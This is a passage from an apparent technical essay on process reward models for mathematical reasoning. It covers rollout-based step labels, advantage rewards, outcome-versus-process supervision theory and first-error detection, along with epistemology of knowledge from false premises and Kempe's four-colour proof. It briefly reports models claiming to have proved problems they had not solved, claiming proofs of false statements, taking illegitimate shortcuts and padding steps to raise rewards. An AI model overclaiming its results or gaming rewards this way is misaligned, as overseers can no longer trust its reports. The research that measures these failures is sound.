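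Soft labels came closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew. With few completions, soft labels are noisy, and advantages are noisier because they depend on two estimates. If the invented proportions above are the true chances, the standard error of the sound step's advantage is about 0.19 with eight completions per prefix. That is larger than the advantage itself, so a second batch could easily make the step look harmful. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. Peiyi Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that soft labels trained a reward model about as well as hard ones.

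The choice of completer matters as much as the number of completions, because a step's usefulness depends on the solver. The step "A quarter is 80, leaving 160" would get 0 on both labels if the completer accepted every earlier line, and 1 on both if it always reread the problem.

In Peiyi Wang and colleagues' tests, larger completers gave better labels. A completer did noticeably worse if its training data left out the questions used for the check, and Wang and colleagues suggest training completers on those questions beforehand. That may well reduce the number of sound steps that fail the check, but a completer that has memorized an answer could also reach it from an unhelpful prefix.

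The reward model trained on the hard labels, also called Math-Shepherd, was used to pick one of 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter model generated for each competition problem. The chosen answer was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote.

An example from Math-Shepherd shows what its step scores measure. In a question from a Hungarian national exam, the first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, and the first six terms have the same sum as the first seven. The outcome reward model scored a wrong solution higher than a right one, 0.84 to 0.73. Math-Shepherd scored the wrong solution's faulty second step only 0.53. But the right solution, as printed, also has an error in its second step, where it gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d* instead of 108 + 15*d*, and Math-Shepherd scored that step 0.85.

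The slip doesn't affect the answer because the two sums are equal only if the seventh term, 18 + 6*d*, is zero, which makes *d* equal to −3 whatever the first six terms add up to. A score of 0.85 is therefore a sensible estimate of the chance of a right answer, but it is a poor measure of whether the step is true.

### Advantage as the reward for a step

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of a right answer. A step that merely keeps the solver in a promising position then earns no reward. The paper adds that the completions should come from a separate model, called the prover, rather than the model in training.

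A prover is helpful only if it succeeds from some prefixes and fails from others. Suppose a prover can solve the tank problem from any unfinished solution. The value is then 1 until the last step, so every earlier step, including the slip, has an advantage of 0. Only the last step's reward depends on whether the trace succeeds, which amounts to outcome supervision. A prover that always fails is equally uninformative about the early steps.

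The researchers trained verifiers to predict progress under suitable provers and used them to guide a search for solutions. This search was more than 8% more accurate than one guided by an outcome reward model, and it used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if a developer rewards each step with its advantage under any one policy (a rule for choosing the next step), the best policy under those rewards is also the best under the original reward. In the tank problem, for example, the advantages in each trace added up to its reward minus 0.75, and subtracting the same number from every trace's reward doesn't change which traces are best. In practice, developers have to estimate the advantages, and Jia and colleagues show that the resulting loss depends on how accurate the estimates are and how well they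 cover the steps a policy might take.

The two results are compatible. Even a prover that can reach the correct answer from every unfinished solution satisfies the theorem, because its advantages add up to the reward minus 1. It leads to the same best policy as any other prover, but doesn't help a model find that policy.

Jia and colleagues also prove that using the value after each step, which is what a soft label estimates, as the reward can lead to a worse policy. For example, a solver can raise its total reward by padding. Trace A's soft labels add up to 0.875 + 1 = 1.875. If the solver first writes "240 litres is 24,000 centilitres", which leaves the chance of success at 0.75, the total rises to 2.625. The advantage of this pointless step is 0, so it would not change a sum of advantages.

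### When outcome data are as good as step data

Jia and colleagues' main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs only modestly more data than process supervision. Developers commonly assume that it needs far more, because a single number for a whole trace contains so little information.

Someone collects *n* traces using one policy and records only the total reward of each. They then choose the function for rewarding individual steps whose totals best fit the recorded ones, by least squares. Let *J*(π) be the true average reward of some other policy π, and *Ĵ*(π) the average that the fitted function predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every π:

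|*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)| ≲ *H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps in a trace, |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". *C*, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often π takes that step in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

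- The total reward is the sum of rewards for the steps, each of which depends only on the current state and the step taken there.
- The true reward function is one of the candidates.
- The traces are independent samples from the same policy.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and step, and not on how the solver got there.

Surprisingly, the theorem's *C* compares single steps rather than whole traces, even though one would expect fitted rewards to go wrong by overrating the first half of a trace and underrating the second, so that the errors cancel. If many different first halves lead to the same state, and many different second halves follow it, the errors have to cancel in every combination. They can do so only if they are nearly the same for all the first halves and nearly the opposite for all the second halves. Such errors would do little harm, because they would also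 cancel in the new combinations that another policy produces.

This argument depends on different traces passing through the same state, which is a problem for language models. If the state is the whole text so far, two traces never share a state after they diverge. When discussing a training method that treats language models this way, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces. If a newly trained model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps in a row, it is more than a million times as likely to write the whole sequence, and *C* is at least that large. The theorem would be more useful for reasoning if prefixes with the same meaning, such as all those that correctly conclude that 180 litres are left, could be treated as one state.

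The number of traces needed also grows with their length. If traces are ten times as long, keeping the bound the same requires a thousand times as many of them, other things being equal. Jia and colleagues say it may be possible to remove such factors.

The theorem also bounds only the error in a policy's average total reward, which doesn't determine whether each step is valid, because many different step rewards have the same totals. For example, a function could give 1 to a last step that states the right answer and 0 to every other step. It would fit outcome data perfectly and predict every policy's average reward exactly, yet give "a quarter is 60" and "a quarter is 80" the same score. Outcome data can therefore be as good as step data for finding a policy that gets right answers, and still be useless for finding false steps.

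### Rollout labels compared with judges and people

On competition problems, the Math-Shepherd reward model chose better solutions than one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. Peiyi Wang and colleagues give two likely reasons. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while weaker open models wrote the ones in the test. The Math-Shepherd dataset was also four times larger.

Zheng and colleagues found the reverse on ProcessBench, where the model trained on PRM800K did much better. The two tests measure different abilities. To choose between finished solutions, a model only has to predict which is likely to have the right answer, and rollout labels estimate that likelihood. On ProcessBench, a model has to find the earliest false step, even if a good solver could recover from it.

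The other cheap option is to have a language model inspect the steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested both kinds of model on ProcessBench, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reprints some of the scores for models with around 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, averaged 19.9 when asked to find the errors and 28.9 after training on Math-Shepherd's labels. But Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model from the same family, averaged 32.6 without that training.

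The averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. On grade-school problems, the model trained on rollout labels scored 62.5 and the general-purpose judge 36.5. On the hardest set, the trained model scored 7.7 and the judge 27.4. One would expect this if rollout labels are least reliable where completers usually fail, although Math-Shepherd's training problems were also much easier than those in the hardest set.

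*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* describes human labels as high-quality but very expensive, and combines rollouts with a model judge. Combining them makes sense because they tend to make different mistakes. Rollouts pass incorrect steps when the completions still reach the right answer, and fail correct steps on difficult problems. A judge can identify an incorrect step even when the final answer is right, but may miss a subtle mistake that leads every completion to a wrong answer.

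### Finding the first error from outcomes

Rollouts take a lot of compute, since every step needs its own batch of completions. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids them by training a model to estimate, from each prefix, the chance that the final answer will be correct. A sharp fall in this score from one step to the next suggests a mistake, and the method locates the first error by applying a threshold to the relative change. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is a loss of 62.5%. A fall doesn't prove that a step is false, because a valid step into a dead end could also cause one.

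Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the first error into the model itself. For each step *t* it predicts *h*(*t*), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at that step, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. The probability of getting to the end of a trace with *T* steps without going wrong is

*S*(*T*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*T*))

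and each step's reward is log(1 − *h*(*t*)). If *h* is 0.6 for the first step of trace B and 0.5 for the second, *S* is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The rewards are log 0.4 and log 0.5, which add up to log 0.2, so the rewards for the steps always account exactly for the predicted chance of success.

Zhang and colleagues use "going wrong" in an unusual sense, to mean entering a state from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. They count a trace as having gone wrong if and only if its final answer is wrong. Trace C therefore never goes wrong, although it opens with the same false words as B. Whether those words count as a mistake depends on what comes after them.

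Besides final answers, the model's training data include the position of the first error in traces with wrong answers, taken from Math-Shepherd's step labels. Zhang and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by having the model pick the best of 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Its choice was right 56.6% of the time when it was trained with all the positions, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 38.2% with none. A majority vote scored 44.8% and an ordinary outcome reward model 49.2%, so the method did worse than either when trained only on whether the final answers were right.

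*The Weakest Link Tells It All* tries to do without error positions. It assumes that a trace is wrong if and only if at least one of its prefixes contains an error, and treats the task as multiple instance learning. In multiple instance learning, only groups of items have labels, and the learner must infer which items explain the labels. Here the group is the trace, the items are its prefixes, and the label records whether the answer was wrong.

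The obvious approach is to score the trace by its most suspicious prefix. When the researchers tried this, the model quickly became an outcome reward model. Its predictions meant something only at the last prefix, which contains the whole trace and so is enough to predict the label. They therefore used a weighted average of all the prefixes' error probabilities *p*ₜ, in which more suspicious prefixes count for more:

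trace score = sum of *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, where *w*ₜ is proportional to exp(*p*ₜ/α)

The number α controls how uneven the weights are. If two prefixes have error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 and their maximum is 0.9. The weighted score is about 0.65 when α is 1 and about 0.90 when α is 0.1. A small α fits the assumption better but concentrates the training signal on one prefix. Increasing α spreads the signal more widely, with a greater risk of penalizing correct prefixes that come before a mistake.

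The researchers trained their models on Math-Shepherd's 445,000 traces, discarding the step labels and keeping only whether each answer was right. On ProcessBench, the method averaged 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the best competing method trained from outcomes scored 38.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.6 against 30.9. The same two models scored 27.8 and 21.8 when trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The larger model's lead came entirely from the two easier sets of problems, and at least one competing method beat it on the two harder sets.

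Even these results depend on some step labels. The researchers chose α = 1 because it scored best on one of the four sets in ProcessBench, where humans labeled the first error. They needed these labels because outcome labels alone can't show which setting finds errors best.

In another experiment, they took 30,000 human-labelled traces from PRM800K and kept only whether each contained an error anywhere, regardless of its final answer. With α at 0.2, their method came close to a model trained on all the step labels. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in knowing whether a trace contains an error, and that locating the error may be manageable once that is certain. Final answers don't provide that certainty, since trace C would be labelled free of errors because its answer is right. They acknowledge this problem, and that their method still does worse than training on human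 step labels.

### How far to trust an estimate of success

A model trained to reproduce soft labels will give the same score to two prefixes that are both labeled 0.375, even if its training data contains thousands of prefixes like the first and none like the second. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model to predict both the chance of success and how reliable that prediction is.

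Their model describes the chance of success with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. It has a mean μ, which is the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the curve is narrower. Its standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ at 0.375, σ is about 0.24 if κ is 3 and about 0.05 if κ is 99.

Training uses the number of successful completions out of 16 directly, and rewards the model for having given that number a high probability. Suppose 6 of 16 succeed. A model that predicted a success chance of exactly 0.375 would have given this result a probability of about 20%, while one that treated every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely would have given it 1/17, or about 6%. If 14 had succeeded, the first model would have given that result only about 0.005%, and the second still about 6%. A confident prediction therefore increases the reward only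 when it is close to the observed proportion. A further penalty discourages high concentration when the mean is far from that proportion.

Li and colleagues trained four models this way on mathematical and other problems with images. Each model then chose among 16 solutions per problem, with a penalty for solutions with many uncertain steps. Averaged over four sets of problems, accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with the same models trained on the proportions alone.

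The estimates can also save computing power. Li and colleagues generate solutions in small batches and stop when a cautious estimate of the best solution's score is higher than an optimistic estimate of any other's. Otherwise, they take a promising competitor, cut it at a step that looks bad or uncertain, and generate new endings from that point. Compared with always generating 16 full solutions, this used 17% to 34% less text and gave slightly more accurate answers.

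A more reliable estimate of the chance of success helped the models choose between solutions but hardly improved their ability to find false steps. On a test with human labels for each step, the overall score stayed at 61.9 for one of the four models, rose by about a point or less for two others, and fell by about half a point for the fourth.

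## Right answers from wrong steps, and wrong answers from right steps

Trace C reaches the right answer through two wrong steps, so even a perfect estimate of a solver's chance of success won't always reveal a false step. Sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these mismatches reasoning false positives and reasoning false negatives. Both mislead a developer who judges steps by the answer.

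### How often right answers hide wrong steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they gave it only five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on those that reached the right answer. They then trained some versions further on the solutions or steps that a reward model scored highest.

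In the test, each version again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with right final answers from each version for wrong steps.

| Training | How researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
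| Outcome only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

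The first two versions got nearly the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained only on outcomes had wrong steps behind its right answers almost twice as often. The size of that difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to mark an error, and 31.7% if one was enough.

In one of this version's solutions, a man uses six face masks a day. To find how many he uses in two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and correctly answered 12.

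Choosing solutions with an outcome reward model reduced wrong steps nearly as much as choosing them with a process reward model. The outcome model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched human step labels more often (85%) than outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself and compare it with the solution's. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where wrong steps are more likely to lead to highly rated results.

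Newer models still reach right answers through wrong steps on harder problems. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people judged over 5,000 proofs by language models. Requiring a correct proof as well as a right answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. In 67 of them, both the expert and an automatic auditor found that the model had taken an illegitimate shortcut.

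Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contain a false step. Most of these steps did no harm. In eight cases the model repaired the step or made it in an exploratory passage, seven steps concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't change the answer.

The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. Part of one question asked whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down", reasoning that the mute reduces the amplitude. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) lie below 14. The model counted the eigenvalue 0 and a pair it took to be equal. The pair are actually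 about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

These studies measured different faults, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A proof that leaves out a necessary case is incorrect, but Yeadon and colleagues don't count a missing justification as a false step. They also acknowledge that their labellers' access to the correct answers could have made errors easier to miss in solutions that reached the right answer.

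### Why short answers hide errors and proofs don't

A short answer carries little information about how the solver got it. Suppose the solution to a contest problem is 9/20, and the problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator. A solver who wrongly gets 7/22 will still give the correct answer, 29. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives this coincidence of sums as an example. In another of its examples, a solver gets *x* = −827 from a wrong equation and writes the correct value, *x* = 73, in the next line.

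Solvers can also guess. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for every positive integer *k* such that

(C(*n*, 0)^*k* + C(*n*, 1)^*k* + … + C(*n*, *n*)^*k*) / (*n* + 1)

is a whole number for every positive integer *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* is 2, the expression is (1 + 2^*k* + 1)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A solver might guess from this that the answer is all the even numbers, and that guess is correct. The hard part is proving that every even *k* works for every *n*, and a program that compared only answers would never check it.

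The USAMO grades contestants on their proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models on the six problems within hours of the 2025 contest. Two experts graded each solution out of seven points, and none of the eleven models eventually tested averaged more than 0.3 points on problem 5. The graders noticed that models often saw a pattern in small cases and assumed that it always held.

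A problem that begins "prove that" includes the conclusion, so any solver can write the correct last line. Graders therefore have to judge the steps.

The best of the eleven models, a revised DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. *MathArena* (2025) found a similar gap. The leading models did better than the top 1% of human participants on the contests it included, but models scored below 40% on proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

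The gap has since narrowed greatly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 on that same IMO. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and Google's result was officially certified.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores on the 2026 USAMO. A panel of model judges proposed the grades, and people reviewed every one. The paper also reports a test called BrokenArXiv, in which researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. A response passes if it identifies the statement as false or states that the model can't prove it.

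| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | Did not claim to prove a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on short answers but 21 points lower on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but a developer who looked only at short answers would have missed the gap in proof scores.

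The results for false statements are more worrying. GPT-5.4 claimed to have proved them 62% of the time, even though its USAMO proofs were nearly perfect. Any such proof must contain a faulty step. Contest problems ask for proofs of true statements, so high scores on them don't show that a model will notice when no proof exists.

Models have kept improving on contest proofs. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave NVIDIA's Nemotron system 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) unofficially graded several models on the same problems and gave no points for a proof missing any essential step. Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest under that rule.

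### Kempe's proof

In 1879, the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map if countries that share a border must have different colours. The theorem is true, but his proof has a gap that mathematicians missed for eleven years.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set one such country aside, assumed the rest of the map could be coloured with four colours, and then tried to colour the country he had set aside. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he had to free one by recolouring.

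For this he used what is now called a Kempe chain, which consists of a red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it by passing only through red and blue countries. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain keeps the colouring legal and turns the red neighbour blue. This frees red unless the chain also contains the blue neighbour, which would turn red. In that case the chain separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on one side of it frees a colour instead. This method works for any country with four neighbours.

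A country with five neighbours may have two red ones, and Kempe then sometimes needed two swaps, such as turning one red neighbour yellow and the other green. Either swap is legal by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood gave a map on which making both gives the same colour to two countries that share a border. This happens because the first swap can recolour part of the chain of countries that was supposed to stop the second swap from spreading.

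Much of Kempe's work survived. His argument for a region with four neighbours was sound, and Heawood adapted his method to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using Kempe chains and thousands of computer calculations.

Suppose someone had labelled the steps of Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem by whether the theorem was true. In 1879 they would have had no answer key, and if they had relied on expert opinion, they would have marked every step correct, because the experts believed the proof. In 1890 Heawood refuted a step but not the theorem, so they would have had to withdraw those labels and would have had nothing to replace them with. When the theorem was proved in 1976, they would have marked every step correct again, including the one mathematicians had known to be wrong for 86 years.

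Labels based on rollouts would have been wrong in a different way. For almost a century, everyone who tried to complete a proof from Kempe's chains failed, so the chains would have been labeled a bad step.

Heawood found the gap in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem without knowing whether the theorem was true. Confirming that it was true did require judging steps, because the only way to establish a theorem is to prove it. Some mathematicians hesitated to accept the 1976 proof because nobody could check all the calculations by hand.

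### Knowing a conclusion drawn from a false premise

Kempe believed a true theorem because of a faulty proof, so it seems wrong to say he knew it. A philosophical principle often called the "no false lemmas" condition would explain why. In Gilbert Harman's version, "reasoning that essentially involves false conclusions, intermediate or final, cannot give one knowledge."

The principle handles cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true by luck. For example, a man sees what looks like a dog in his yard and infers that there is an animal there. The dog is a toy, but a squirrel is hiding behind a bush. His conclusion is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge, because he inferred it from the false belief that there was a dog.

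Ted Warfield argues that the principle is too strict. In his example, he counts 53 people at his talk and infers that his 100 handouts are enough. He has counted one person twice, so only 52 people are there. His premise is false, yet he surely knows that he has enough handouts.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, agree that Warfield knows this but deny that his knowledge comes from the false premise. He knows that his count came to 53, which supports two beliefs, that exactly 53 people are present and that about 53 are. The first is false, but the second is true, and he knows it without having to say it to himself. They claim his conclusion rests on the second belief. As evidence, they point out that if someone who had counted very carefully told him there were 52 people, he wouldn't start worrying about his handouts.

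Warfield had already considered a simpler version of this reply, in which the person only needs a nearby true belief that his evidence supports. He objected that the man in the yard also has such a belief, since "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is true and follows from his belief that there is a dog. Ball and Blome-Tillmann avoid this objection by requiring the person to know the nearby truth and to base his conclusion on it, and the man in the yard does neither.

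*Knowledge Despite Falsehood* also argues that the false premise isn't essential in such cases, while Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, defends Warfield. Ordinary speakers seem to agree with Warfield. In an experiment reported in *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri found that participants attributed knowledge to someone who inferred a true conclusion from a premise the participants judged to be false. That doesn't quite settle the dispute, because both sides agree that Warfield knows his conclusion but disagree about which belief he relied on.

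Their disagreement matters for written reasoning. If Warfield had written out his reasoning, he would have included the false "53", probably without the true "about 53". A judge should mark the written premise as false but should not infer that the conclusion has no support.

### Harmless errors and lucky ones

Trace C is a different kind of case, closely parallel to an example from Ball and Blome-Tillmann. Bill is going to Toronto in March and finds that the average low is −5 °C. He misremembers how to convert this to Fahrenheit and also mistypes the numbers, and the two mistakes together give 18 °F. He concludes that he needs his winter coat, which is correct but isn't knowledge. If he had typed the numbers correctly, his bad formula would have given 49 °F and he would have left the coat at home.

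(Ball and Blome-Tillmann's own "correct" conversion is also wrong. They get 15 °F, but −5 °C is 23 °F. Their error is harmless, since Bill needs a coat at either temperature.)

One way to distinguish a harmless error from two errors that happen to cancel out is to correct one mistake at a time and leave the rest of the reasoning alone. If Warfield's 53 becomes 52, he still has enough handouts. Trace C, however, gets the right answer only because it contains both mistakes. Its 40 is a quarter of 160, so the solver may have taken a quarter again instead of a third. In that case, if we correct only the first step, the solver takes a quarter of 180 and ends with 135 litres. If we correct only the second, the result is 106.7 litres.

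This test is too lenient for the eigenvalue problem. Replacing the model's equal pair with 11.79 and 11.85 leaves the count unchanged, but the model had no good reason for that count until someone supplied those numbers. A stricter test is to cross out the false step without replacing it and ask whether the rest of what the solver had still supports the answer. Warfield would still know that his count came to about 53, and the solver of the face-mask problem would still have six masks a day and a question about two days. The eigenvalue argument would fail, and so would Kempe's proof, because without the double swap it has no argument for the case of five neighbours.

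A judge can apply either test without an answer key. The first requires only seeing whether the solver's answer changes, and the second requires understanding what supports it. Both tests measure how much an error matters to the answer, not whether the step is true. Uesato and colleagues point out that teachers need to show pupils correct steps, so "there are 2 days in a day" is a bad line in a textbook even though the answer of 12 is right.

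### Right steps and a wrong answer

In a mathematics problem, true premises and valid steps can't lead to a false answer. A wrong answer therefore means the solution has a fault somewhere, but a right answer doesn't rule one out. Consistent with this, all 83 wrong-answer solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' study contained a false step, although the labellers had access to the answers and may have searched those solutions harder as a result.

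However, a single wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong, so a wrong answer is no reason to doubt the solution's other steps, such as the correct division in trace B.

Outside mathematics, a wrong answer doesn't show that the reasoning was mistaken. Suppose Ruth has checked sixty invoices from a supplier and found them all correct. She approves the sixty-first without checking it, and it turns out to contain an overcharge. Her premises were true and gave her good evidence that the invoice was correct, but it wasn't. Her inference isn't valid in the strict sense, since sixty correct invoices don't guarantee another. But a judge who required strict validity would also have to fail her other approvals of this kind, including the ones that turned out well. By the standard of reasonableness, her inference was good, and discovering the overcharge doesn't change that.

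Small risks like this add up over a long argument. If a detective makes ten independent inferences, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if she reasons well every time, she will reach at least one false conclusion in about four out of ten such investigations.

A solver can also reach the right conclusion and then report a different one. QwQ, one of the models that Petrov and colleagues tested, correctly concluded that all even numbers satisfy the condition in problem 5. But it assumed that the final answer had to be a single integer and gave 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards one clearly marked final answer. QwQ's earlier reasoning was not all sound, since its attempts at the problem earned no points for proof.

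Sometimes the answer key is at fault. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known test and judged that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required the solver to choose a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong however well it reasoned.

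## Judging steps that are supposed, explored or later withdrawn

A solver who writes "Try 100 litres" is testing a value, not claiming that 100 litres are left. Many steps are suppositions, guesses or plans, and calling one of these false misunderstands its purpose. A judge has to work out what the solver is using a step for before choosing a standard for it.

### Suppositions and cases

The usual proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that it isn't a fraction of two whole numbers, opens with a false statement:

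1. Suppose √2 = *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then *p*² = 2*q*², so *p*² is even.
3. Odd numbers have odd squares, so *p* is even. Write *p* = 2*r*.
4. Then 4*r*² = 2*q*², so *q*² = 2*r*², and *q* is even too.
5. So *p* and *q* share the factor 2, which contradicts line 1. Therefore √2 is irrational.

No such *p* and *q* exist, so a judge who checked each line for truth would fail line 1 and be unable to assess "*p* is even". Validity is the right standard for lines 2 to 4, because they only have to follow from the supposition. Line 1 doesn't have to follow from anything, but it does have to be a sensible thing to suppose. It is, because it gives the solver an equation to work with.

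In line 5 the solver gives up the supposition, which logicians call discharging it. A solver who doesn't do this makes a mistake, such as stopping at line 4 and reporting that *q* is even, or using "*p* is even" in a later argument about something else.

An invalid step under a supposition is also a fault, and it's easy to miss because the solver is hoping for a contradiction. Someone could "prove" that √4 is irrational by supposing that it equals *p*/*q* in lowest terms, so that *p*² = 4*q*², and concluding that *p* is divisible by 4. That doesn't follow, since 2² is divisible by 4 and 2 isn't. The same mistake about *q* then gives both numbers a common factor, which appears to contradict the supposition.

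Automatic checkers need a way to recognise suppositions. The logic solver in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* excludes any step that contradicts the accepted ones, so it would exclude line 1 unless it treated suppositions separately.

A case in a case analysis works in much the same way. To show that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, a solver might write "Case 1: *n* is even" and note that both terms are then even, then write "Case 2: *n* is odd" and note that both terms are then odd, so their sum is even in either case. She is assuming each heading, not asserting it. The steps inside each case have to be valid, and the cases together have to cover every possibility. If she had left out the odd numbers, her first case would still be valid. The error would be in her conclusion that the result holds for every *n*.

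### Guesses and plans

A guess should be judged by whether it is reasonable. Suppose a solver of the tank problem tries 100 and works backwards. If 100 litres are left after someone draws off a third, there were 150 before that and 200 at the start. The tank actually held 240, which is 1.2 times as much, so the answer is 1.2 × 100 = 120. This technique, called false position, is thousands of years old, and it doesn't require the guess to be right. Palmira's standard for hypotheses allows such a guess if it comes from a good method of making progress.

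A guess can still be bad (trying 0 would lead nowhere), but relying on a guess without testing it is the more serious fault. This was the mistake of the models that saw a pattern in small cases of the olympiad problem and assumed it always held. The fault lies in the later line that treats the pattern as established, not in suspecting it.

A judge can ask whether a plan such as "Find what the first draw leaves, then take a third of that" is sensible and likely to work, but the plan isn't true or false and doesn't follow from anything. If a plan rests on a mistake, such as taking both fractions from the full tank, a judge can fail it before the solver has done any arithmetic. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, call such mistakes conceptual errors and call miscalculations operation errors.

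### Three verdicts on trace D

Trace D begins "A quarter is 80; no, 60, leaving 180." The solver states the first claim as fact, not as a supposition, a guess or a plan, and then withdraws it. Three verdicts on that claim seem possible.

A judge could reach two verdicts on the solver's withdrawn claim that a quarter of 240 is 80. One is that the claim is wrong. The other is that the solver's correction makes up for it. Deleting the claim and its withdrawal leaves trace A, so the answer doesn't depend on the 80. The two verdicts conflict only if the judge has to choose a single label.

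The third verdict, that the slip was useful because it led to a check, is the weakest of the three. Suppose the slip lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.75 to 0.375, as in the invented rollout counts, and the correction raises it to 0.875. The slip has an advantage of −0.375 and the correction +0.5. Together they come to +0.125, the same as trace A's first step, which gets the figure right immediately. So the check was useful for repairing the slip, but the slip itself didn't help.

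Repairs like this may be fairly unusual. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and found that the models' reflections mostly confirmed their earlier work.

### Labelling the slip and the correction separately

A judge who can use several labels doesn't have to choose between these verdicts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided 1,236 long traces into sections, one for each subtask. Human annotators recorded whether each section introduced a new strategy, whether it helped lead to the right answer, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained a correct reflection. If D's slip and correction were in separate sections, the first could be labelled an error and the second a correct and useful reflection.

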